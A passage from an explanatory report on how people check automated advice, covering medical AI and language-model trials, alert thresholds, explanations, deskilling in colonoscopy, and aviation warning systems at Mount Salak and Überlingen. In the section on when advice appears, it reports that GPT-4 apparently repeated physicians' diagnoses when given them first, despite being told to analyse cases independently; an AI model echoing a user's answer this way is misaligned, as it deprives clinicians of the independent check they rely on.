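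Agarwal and colleagues conclude that either the AI or a radiologist should handle most cases alone, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better. Their radiologists had training materials and 50 example cases, much less experience than a department gets from years of use. The falling rejection rate in the blood-clot study suggests that underweighting may be partly temporary.

### Doctors who use language models

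In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, and the adjusted difference of 2 points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

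This trial didn't measure how often doctors rejected a correct suggestion, although people often cite it as evidence that doctors ignore good advice. The researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own, so some physicians may never have received the answers that scored 92%. That score came from only three runs on the same six cases, and the model's lead over physicians working without it could have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

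Later trials have been more favourable to combining doctors with AI. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians made decisions about tests and treatment. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

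The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues did measure rejection directly. When physicians started with a wrong answer and the model offered the right one, they switched to it 64% of the time and rejected it the other 36%. They adopted 77% of the correct advice when they thought its sources supported it, but only 34% when they did not. Citations therefore made correct advice more persuasive, as they did with wrong advice.

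In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans that followed 50.5% of guideline recommendations without help and 70.0% after they reviewed AI advice. They used the advice selectively, mostly for hospital and specialist cases outside their usual work, and very few of their changes made a plan worse. They may have been right to ignore some of it, since earlier research found that language models tend to recommend more tests and referrals than treating physicians do, at a higher projected cost.

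### The warning at Mount Salak

On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight from Jakarta flew into a ridge of Mount Salak, killing all 45 people aboard. The aircraft had a terrain awareness and warning system, which compares the projected flight path with a stored map of the ground. The system worked properly, according to the Indonesian National Transportation Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012).

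The captain knew the system well. He had supervised its certification tests on this type of aircraft and taken part in nine of the test flights. But the crew's chart gave limited information about the terrain, and cloud probably hid the mountain. The crew had descended to 6,000 feet in a sector where the minimum safe altitude was 6,900 feet.

About two minutes before the first warning, the captain showed the terrain display to a potential customer in the cockpit. The aircraft was circling and happened to be pointing north-east, towards flat land. The captain said there was no terrain problem at that moment, and the customer agreed that it was flat. They went on to talk about fuel consumption. Meanwhile the aircraft left the circle and flew south, apparently without the pilots noticing.

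When the captain turned right to go back, the system announced "Terrain ahead, pull up", followed by "Avoid terrain" six times in about six seconds. The copilot asked, "What is that?" Ten seconds after the first warning, the captain switched the terrain warnings off and suggested that the database might be at fault. The aircraft hit the ridge 28 seconds later. Simulator tests showed that the crew could have avoided the ridge by acting within 24 seconds of the first warning, so they still had 14 seconds to act when the captain switched the warnings off.

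This was probably not alert fatigue, since the investigators reported no history of false terrain warnings on the aircraft. The PPV formula offers a better explanation if the captain's own belief about the terrain replaces prevalence. Suppose he put the chance of high ground nearby at one in 1,000, and thought the system would detect high ground 99% of the time and warn falsely 1% of the time when there was none. He would then have put the chance that the warning was true at only about 9%. Even so, he should have climbed, because a needless climb would have done very little harm and he could have looked into the database afterwards.

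The system's manual was not entirely clear on this point, because it required immediate action on a red warning but also allowed pilots who doubted the system's reliability to switch off the forward-looking function. Pilots also fail to follow many collision-avoidance instructions, though the reasons can differ.

The air traffic controller should have been a second safeguard. Jakarta's radar system could warn of aircraft flying too low, but nobody had entered the terrain data for the area around Mount Salak. The controller was handling 14 aircraft without an assistant or supervisor, and did not notice that the Superjet had vanished until 24 minutes after the crash.

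### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to reduce false alerts is to raise the threshold. Suppose that in the example of 10,000 patients, a higher threshold lowers sensitivity from 90% to 60% and raises specificity from 95% to 99%. False alerts fall from 495 to 99, and the PPV rises from 15% to 38%. But the system misses 40 patients instead of 10, so the hospital avoids about 13 false alerts for each extra patient missed. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether staff were responding to the alerts before, because an ignored alert has the same result as a missed one.

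Hospitals also can't copy each other's thresholds. To catch 60% of cases with the second Epic model, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory 37.

Ranking alerts keeps the less certain ones but puts the most urgent first. In the blood-clot study, the AI moved each scan it flagged to the top of the radiologist's queue. A false alarm at the top delays everyone below it, including any patient whose clot the AI missed. The benefit was also unclear. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours while the number of scans grew by 16%, but the average for patients with clots rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think radiologists may have spent longer reviewing the flagged scans.

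Suppressing repeats helps when the same patient keeps triggering an alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts for eight hours after the first, and the total number of alerts fell substantially. The first alert was still usually false, because the rule doesn't make it more accurate. The rule can also silence alerts for a patient who gets worse during those eight hours. At Emory, the model's first correct alert typically came only 1.9 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. If a nurse dismissed that alert, the patient could develop sepsis long before the next one.

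To limit nuisance alerts, terrain warning systems search only a narrow strip ahead of the aircraft, and widen the search when it turns. At Mount Salak, the first warning came four seconds after the captain began his turn towards the high ground. A wider search might have warned the crew earlier, but it would also produce more warnings about mountains that an aircraft is safely passing.

Better data can reduce false alerts and missed cases at the same time, which none of the other remedies can do. But someone has to collect the data and keep them up to date. The second Epic model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and between 10% and 30% of sepsis patients at the four sites developed sepsis in that hour with no result available. A hospital could test blood sooner, but this would mean more work for the nurses and the laboratory. In Jakarta, the radar already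 had the necessary software, but the operator added the data for Mount Salak only after the accident.

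## What helps people check advice

Making operators more sceptical of software is easy, but it isn't enough to make a check safer. A safeguard has to lower the share of wrong advice that operators accept (*a* in the formula for a human check) without raising the share of correct advice they reject (*r*) so much that the benefit disappears. Developers have tried to do this by explaining the advice, changing when it appears and showing how confident the software is. Hospitals and airlines can also train operators and help them maintain the skills they need to judge a case for themselves.

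### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to give the clinician or pilot the reasons for a recommendation, so that they can recognize bad advice by its bad reasons. This works only if explanations of wrong advice tend to look worse than explanations of correct advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of recommendations are wrong, and that the explanation looks sound for 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. A recommendation then has a 31% chance of being wrong if its explanation looks weak, and a 7% chance if it looks sound. If explanations looked sound equally often for correct and wrong advice, the chance would be 10% either way, and reading them would not help detect errors.

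*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of advice on chest X-rays, similarly distinguishes between "revealing" and "misleading" explanations of wrong advice. A revealing explanation is poor, which helps the doctor reject the advice. Radiologists rate a misleading explanation as largely correct. An explanation can therefore describe the X-ray accurately and still make a doctor's decision worse.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice that a model was biased. Their 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After two cases without AI, they saw three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately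 biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model relied on.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no AI, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 73.0% | |
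| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when using the biased model, and that difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial can't rule out a modest benefit, but clinicians with a heatmap still did much worse than clinicians with no AI.

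The main problem with a heatmap is that it shows which parts of an X-ray influenced the model, but not what the model inferred from them. The biased model's heatmap could highlight areas of low bone density, which is common in people over 80. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia, work out that the model was responding to age, and discard its score. As Jabbour told Malcom and Smith, clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heatmap would help even less if the model used the right part of the lung but misinterpreted it.

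Heatmaps may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap brought it to 88.5%, not a significant further improvement.

Written explanations are easier to follow, but this can make wrong advice more convincing. The cited sources had the same effect in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to language models, cites research in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers.

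### When the advice appears

A doctor who sees the software's answer straight away examines the case with that answer in mind. Asking the doctor for a provisional answer first should preserve an independent judgement to compare with the advice.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it helps people to record their own answers before seeing an AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, and eight saw it after recording their own answers. On findings about which radiologists seldom disagree, those who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. With so few participants, these small differences could easily be due to chance.

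Answering first did not take longer, as both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image. But the radiologists who answered first changed only about 5% of their answers that conflicted with the AI's, which preserves first answers whether they are right or wrong. Across all findings, the radiologists who answered first were 90% accurate, the other group was 91% accurate, and the AI was 94% accurate.

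Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to force people to reflect. In one, people gave an answer before seeing the advice. In another, they saw the advice only if they requested it, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants were members of the public recruited online. They looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures.

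| Identifying the ingredient | No AI | Immediate advice with explanation | Forced reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but not noticeably more accurate overall. The advice was correct on three quarters of the questions, and the table's figures imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. People apparently became more sceptical of correct advice too.

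This trade would be worse with more accurate software. With the same changes and software that was wrong in 5% of cases, forced reflection would gain about 1 percentage point from the wrong advice and lose almost 5 from the correct advice. The estimated loss is rough because it comes from averages with a margin of error of several points. People might also behave differently if errors were rarer. Still, a hospital that adds forced reflection should measure how it affects people's responses to correct advice as well as wrong advice.

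The three forced-reflection designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one. Buçinca and colleagues did not report how much time each design took, though one always added 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. They also rated the forced-reflection designs as more complex than immediate advice, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale.

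The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the advice was wrong, forced reflection raised their share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 US physicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 customised to give its own diagnosis and discuss it with the user. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first, using conventional resources, scored 75% before seeing the model's opinion and 82% afterwards. The overall difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

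This doesn't show that seeing the advice first is safer. The researchers planted no errors, and the model alone scored at least as well as the physicians using it. When a model is that good, any design that makes people follow it more closely will tend to raise their scores. A hospital worried about rare, dangerous errors would need to know how each group responded to wrong advice.

The model may also repeat the physician's diagnoses if it receives them first. This seems to have happened even though Everett and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently. Developers could avoid this by sending the physician's answer only after the model has finished its own analysis.

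Advice on request has had less testing in medicine. Physicians in the ChatGPT trials by Qazi and colleagues could choose whether to consult the model, but the researchers didn't compare this with showing the advice automatically. Advice on request is unsuitable for sepsis alerts and terrain warnings, which are meant to draw attention to a danger the clinician or pilot hasn't noticed.

People are sometimes better at catching a machine's mistakes than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already read. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The researchers hid who the first reader was in half the cases, so distrust of AI may not be the only reason, and the AI's mistakes may have been easier to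 recognise. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, because it had made more errors.

### Confidence and abstention

Operators could check more efficiently if they knew which recommendations were most likely to be wrong. Software is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In this invented example, the software makes 1,000 recommendations and its confidence is perfectly calibrated:

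| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Correct | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 700 | 686 | 14 |
| 85% | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |

If a doctor has time to check 100 recommendations, a random selection would contain about 8 errors on average, while the 100 with the lowest confidence would contain 40. The doctor would still have to recognise those errors.

Software can be calibrated and still not help doctors choose which recommendations to check. This software is right 91.6% of the time overall, so it would be calibrated if it gave every recommendation a confidence of 91.6%. Overconfidence is more dangerous. If only 90% of the recommendations in the top row were correct, that row would contain 70 errors, all among the recommendations doctors had been told to worry about least. A hospital can detect overconfidence only by comparing the software's confidence with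 what happened to its own patients.

The software can also abstain, or decline to give advice, when it is too uncertain. Suppose the doctor would otherwise accept every recommendation and make 84 errors in total. If the software abstains on the 100 cases in the bottom row and the doctor gets 20% of them wrong, the total falls to 64. But if these cases are hard for the doctor too, and the doctor gets 60% wrong, the total rises to 104.

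Abstaining more often isn't necessarily safer either. The software got 15% of the 200 cases in the middle row wrong. If it declined those too, and the doctor got 20% of all 300 declined cases wrong, there would be 74 errors instead of 64. Developers therefore need to know doctors' error rate on the cases the software hands back, which an average for all patients doesn't measure.

Software also has to make it obvious when it is withholding advice. If a sepsis alert doesn't appear because a blood result is missing, a nurse may take the missing alert as a sign that the patient is well. Advice can also mislead when it returns, as the flight director crossbars may have done when they reappeared on Air France 447.

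There is less evidence on how people use confidence information. Buçinca and colleagues tested a design that showed the AI's advice immediately and stated the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain. Participants did no better with this design than with an explanation alone.

Fogliato and colleagues showed the veterinary radiologists a confidence score for each finding, and added a red triangle if the score was 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the output immediately reported 20% of findings with scores of 55% to 59%, but 48% of those with scores of 60% to 65%. Among those who gave their own answer before seeing it, the figures were 25% and 40%. The small difference in confidence can't justify such a large jump, and the triangle probably caused much of it. A display that turns a graded score into a yes-or-no mark can undo the benefit of showing the score.

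The best result for this kind of safeguard comes from the second ChatGPT trial, in which physicians did better when given benchmark results and traffic-light ratings. The ratings did not rely on ChatGPT's own confidence. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so there were far more errors for the ratings to expose than there would be in ordinary use. None of these trials tested abstention.

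### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

To catch wrong advice, operators need to be able to do at least part of the task themselves. They may get worse at the task if software does it for them every day.

Colonoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this rate at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. After that, the centres used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers looked back at examinations done without AI and compared the detection rate in the three months before its introduction with the rate in the three months after. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000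 colonoscopies.

The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so any extra adenomas the doctors missed were probably mostly less dangerous.

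This was an observational study, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, and the doctors may have been more rushed. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as would be expected if their initial rates were partly good luck (regression to the mean).

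Another reason for caution is that the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived, though this difference was not significant after adjustment. A decline in the doctors' skill would explain this fall only if it outweighed the AI's help, whereas fewer adenomas among the later patients would explain the falls both with and without AI.

If the decline was real, it could also distort trials of AI. AI appears to add 2.9 points when compared with unassisted examinations in the second period, but to lose 3.1 points when compared with the doctors' earlier performance. A trial in which the same doctors alternate between working with and without AI could therefore overstate AI's benefit.

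In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the same decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is a less established measure than the adenoma detection rate.

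| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after removal were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian results are evidence against a lasting loss of that size. They are less informative about beginners, because some did only a few examinations in the last phase and all had gained experience in the meantime.

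The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a decline may disappear after the AI is removed. Such a recovery would fit a drop in attention better than a loss of skill, and doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience seem unlikely to lose much skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors became less focused and felt less responsible when they worked without the AI.

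Other studies are more encouraging but have similar weaknesses. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI did not fall after AI was introduced, but growing experience over that period could have hidden a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with AI later performed better on quality measures, but they studied only six doctors.

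### What pilots practise

Aviation has worried about this problem for longer, because autopilots do most of the flying on airline flights. Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work that automation normally does, such as keeping track of position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Pilots need these skills to notice when automated advice is wrong.

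Airline pilots regularly use simulators to practise responding to resolution advisories and to emergencies that are too rare or dangerous to rehearse in flight. But this training prepares them only for the situations it includes, as the Air France 447 crew's lack of high-altitude simulator practice showed.

Working without the software from time to time may not be enough. In the second period of the Polish study, doctors did 47% of the examinations without AI. If the AI caused the fall in detection, this much unaided practice did not prevent it. Feedback is one important difference between this practice and a simulator session. An instructor can tell a pilot about a missed warning, whereas a colonoscopist rarely learns about a missed polyp soon enough to connect it with the examination.

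Training can also help people check advice, although results are mixed. Explaining automation bias to Skitka's students reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors, and physicians in the first ChatGPT trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after taking an AI course. Hospitals could borrow from aviation by planting errors in practice cases and then telling doctors which ones they missed, but these experiments did not test this.

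### Measured effects and user approval

For many safeguards, there is better evidence that people like them than that they prevent errors. The review of explanations in medical imaging judged only 8 of its 51 studies to have a low risk of bias. One of the 8 was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy, but a survey can't show whether heatmaps improved their decisions. Another randomly assigned 118 people who were not medical experts to different kinds of explanation. They preferred counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The researchers used questionnaires to measure the participants' understanding, trust and satisfaction.

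Approval can be misleading even when a tool improves decisions. At least 95% of the physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues said they would use the language model in their daily work, and their diagnostic scores rose. But they couldn't tell from the experience whether they would have caught a serious error. The veterinary radiologists who answered first found the AI less useful than the others did, though they may have been slightly better at resisting its mistakes.

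Forced reflection and training about automation bias have made people follow wrong advice less often, but the studies tested members of the public and students. Case-by-case accuracy ratings improved physicians' decisions in one trial, though its error rate was unrealistically high. Having radiologists give a provisional answer first has a small and uncertain benefit. Clinicians approve of heatmaps, but heatmaps have not been shown to protect them from a biased model, so an assurance case shouldn't assume that adding heatmaps will make doctors accept wrong advice less often.

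## Collision-avoidance advice and the rule to obey it

Explanations, provisional answers and confidence scores all take time to use, and a pilot may have only 15 seconds to avoid another aircraft. Pilots must therefore obey a resolution advisory at once, without first judging whether it is right, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else. Disobeying it can endanger another crew that is following its own advisory.

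### How TCAS II times its advice

TCAS II calculates both the time until closest approach and the time until the aircraft are at the same height. Two aircraft that are 2,000 feet apart in height and converging vertically at 3,000 feet per minute will be level in 40 seconds. According to the FAA, the system normally issues an advisory only when both times fall below limits that depend on altitude.

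| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Vertical separation it aims for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1,000 feet above ground | 20 seconds | None | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds | 300 feet |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds | 350 feet |
| 20,000 to 42,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds | 600 feet |

Longer time limits would give pilots more time to respond but would also produce more needless alerts. Time alone is a poor guide when aircraft converge slowly. Two jets one nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots have three minutes until they meet, but a small turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS II therefore also applies fixed limits on distance and height.

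The margins depend on a prompt response. The system's calculations allow the pilot five seconds to react, then assume a pull or push of a quarter of the force of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. Suppose an aircraft flying level at 8,000 feet gets an instruction to climb 25 seconds before it would meet another at the same height. A pilot who responds after five seconds gains about 460 feet in that time, but one who responds after ten gains about 335, which is less than the 350 the system aims for.

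TCAS II keeps recalculating after the first advisory. If the other aircraft manoeuvres in a way that cancels the benefit of that advisory, the system can call for a faster climb or descent, or reverse the advised direction. It allows the pilot only two and a half seconds to react to these later instructions.

When both aircraft have TCAS II, each computer sends the other a message every second to rule out one direction. If one computer selects a climb, for example, the other is restricted to downward advisories. One computer usually detects the danger slightly earlier and selects first. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the one whose transponder has the higher address reverses its selection.

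### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS II were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Tupolev Tu-154 taking 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, found that the controller did not notice in time that the aircraft were getting too close.

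| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | Pilot starts to descend as TCAS announces "Climb, climb" | TCAS announces "Descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it | |
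| 22 | | TCAS announces "Increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS announces "Increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict between the two instructions. A copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls pulled back on the column, which stopped the descent from getting steeper, but pushed the column forward again after the controller repeated his instruction. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. According to the BFU timeline of the last minute, the navigator thought the Boeing would pass below them. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS strengthened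 its instruction to climb, and the copilot repeated it. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS. They would probably have avoided each other if both crews had followed the same source. TCAS had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller had told only the Tupolev to descend, and by the time of the collision it was 1,110 feet below its original height. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the two would have passed more than 1,000 feet apart.

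The rules did not make clear which one to follow. The BFU found that international and national regulations, manufacturers' instructions and airlines' procedures were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that ambiguity in the international rules had led regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently.

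### Follow the advisory, not the controller

FAA guidance now explicitly says that pilots should follow a resolution advisory if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. A controller who learns of an advisory must not contradict it, and is not responsible for the usual separation until the aircraft has returned to its assigned height or its crew has accepted a new instruction.

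Pilots have good reasons to prefer TCAS to a controller in the last half-minute. It coordinates with the other aircraft every second, whereas the Zurich controller took almost eight seconds to speak his first instruction. Most controllers also don't know that TCAS has issued an advisory until a pilot reports it. The Boeing's crew, busy flying the manoeuvre, reported theirs 23 seconds after it began.

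Pilots may still disregard an advisory if obeying would endanger the flight, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. They then take responsibility for avoiding it. The second exception is risky because pilots can misidentify the other aircraft or lose sight of it, and the FAA has recorded cases of both.

A crew that follows TCAS advice also needs protection when the other crew does not. At the time of the Überlingen collision, TCAS II version 7.0 could reverse its advice, but *TCAS II version 7.1* describes cases in which it failed to do so while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. This can happen when both aircraft are descending, one on TCAS's instructions and the other on a controller's. Version 7.1 detects this situation and can reverse the advice, so that the crew following TCAS climbs instead.

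In *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, Chludzinski (2009) assessed the new version for the FAA using simulated encounters. The change to how TCAS II reverses its advice makes a repeat of the Überlingen collision less likely, but does not rule it out. When both aircraft have TCAS II, the system can reverse its advice only once per encounter, so it can't adapt if a crew changes direction again.

### How often pilots obey

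Many pilots don't follow the rule correctly, even though it is clear. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from nine million flight hours to check how pilots responded to resolution advisories. They classed only 38% of the advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots flew in the opposite direction or did not follow the instruction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), gives a figure of 34% for opposite manoeuvres alone.

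Some pilots responded late, so the share of advisories followed was much higher after 12 seconds, although almost a third were still not flown correctly. But FlightGlobal reported that compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long the instructions lasted. About half of pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, even though the analysts allowed a generous margin. The American figures of 65% for climbs and 70% for descents are much higher, but different definitions of compliance could explain part of the gap.

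Pilots gave a more favourable account in a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, summarised in *TCAS RA Not Followed*, reporting that 15% of advisories had not been followed. The main reason, given in 45% of those cases, was that they had seen the other aircraft. Pilots who reacted late or too gently may have believed they had complied. The radar study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, did not examine pilots' reasons, so it can't show whether this was the case. It found that an average of 50 aircraft a day were flying with resolution advisories unavailable for longer than the rules allow.

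These results weaken any assurance case that assumes full compliance. Simulations cited by Katz and colleagues suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when only one aircraft has it and 62 when both have it and both crews respond, and most of that difference depends on the second crew responding. The results don't show that more than half of the encounters became dangerous, since many advisories are precautionary. EUROCONTROL also acknowledged that its study was poorly placed to measure the effect on safety.

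### How ACAS X calculates its table

Engineers calculate the cost table for ACAS X by treating an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken. The model has four parts.

The state describes the current situation. For vertical advice, it consists of the five quantities mentioned earlier, including the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. That time represents all horizontal motion, which keeps the table manageable and works because climbing or descending does little to change it. With 20 possible values for each quantity, there would be 3.2 million states. Replacing the time with the distance, bearing, relative heading and two horizontal speeds would increase that to 512 billion.

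The actions are the available advisories, plus giving no advisory. The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state. It represents the other aircraft's motion as random accelerations that average zero, with small ones more likely than large ones. In the model, a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting to respond each second. This accounts for pilots who respond slowly, but not for those who manoeuvre in the wrong direction.

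The last part is the set of penalties for collisions and advisories. Advisories carry a penalty so that the software issues fewer needless ones.

The cost of taking action *a* in state *s* is then:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + sum over next states s′ of [P(s′ | s, a) × lowest Q(s′, a′)]

Here *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability of reaching the next state, and the last term is the cost of the best action available there. Evaluating this requires the later costs, so the computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where the cost depends only on whether the aircraft collide, and works backwards one step at a time. This method is called dynamic programming.

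Suppose that two aircraft are on a collision course and that, at each of two steps, the software can either wait or issue an instruction to climb. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and each instruction a penalty of 10. If the software waits, there is a 10% chance that the aircraft will still be on a collision course at the next step, because the other aircraft will probably change height. If it issues the instruction, the chance is 1%.

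| Decision | Cost of waiting | Cost of climbing | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 | 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 20 | Climb |
| First | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 10 + 0.01 × 20 = 10.2 | Wait |

Waiting at the first decision has a low expected penalty because the software can still tell the pilot to climb at the second. Under this policy, 1 encounter in 1,000 ends in a collision and 1 in 10 leads to an instruction. Telling the pilot to climb immediately, and again if necessary, would cut collisions to 1 in 10,000, but every crew would get an instruction. The software would choose that policy if the penalty for an instruction were less than about 1. The penalties therefore express a judgement about how many needless alerts are acceptable to prevent one collision.

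If neither a climb nor a descent can prevent a collision, the table recommends no advisory, because in the same calculation an instruction would add a penalty without any benefit.

### Using the table in flight

In flight, the real situation usually falls between the states listed in the table, so the software interpolates between the nearest entries before it averages the costs over the possible situations.

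Some requirements are easier to apply during flight than to build into the table. For example, the software can add a cost to descending near the ground. When another aircraft's computer has ruled out a direction, ACAS X puts a very large cost on advisories in that direction. This lets it coordinate with TCAS II, which will remain in use for many years. If there are several intruders, the software finds each action's highest cost against any one of them and chooses the action whose highest cost is lowest.

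ACAS X's table also makes updates easier. TCAS II's rules interact, so a small change to one can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. Manufacturers must then translate the rules into code. With ACAS X, they can load a new table instead, although engineers still have to test the advice it produces.

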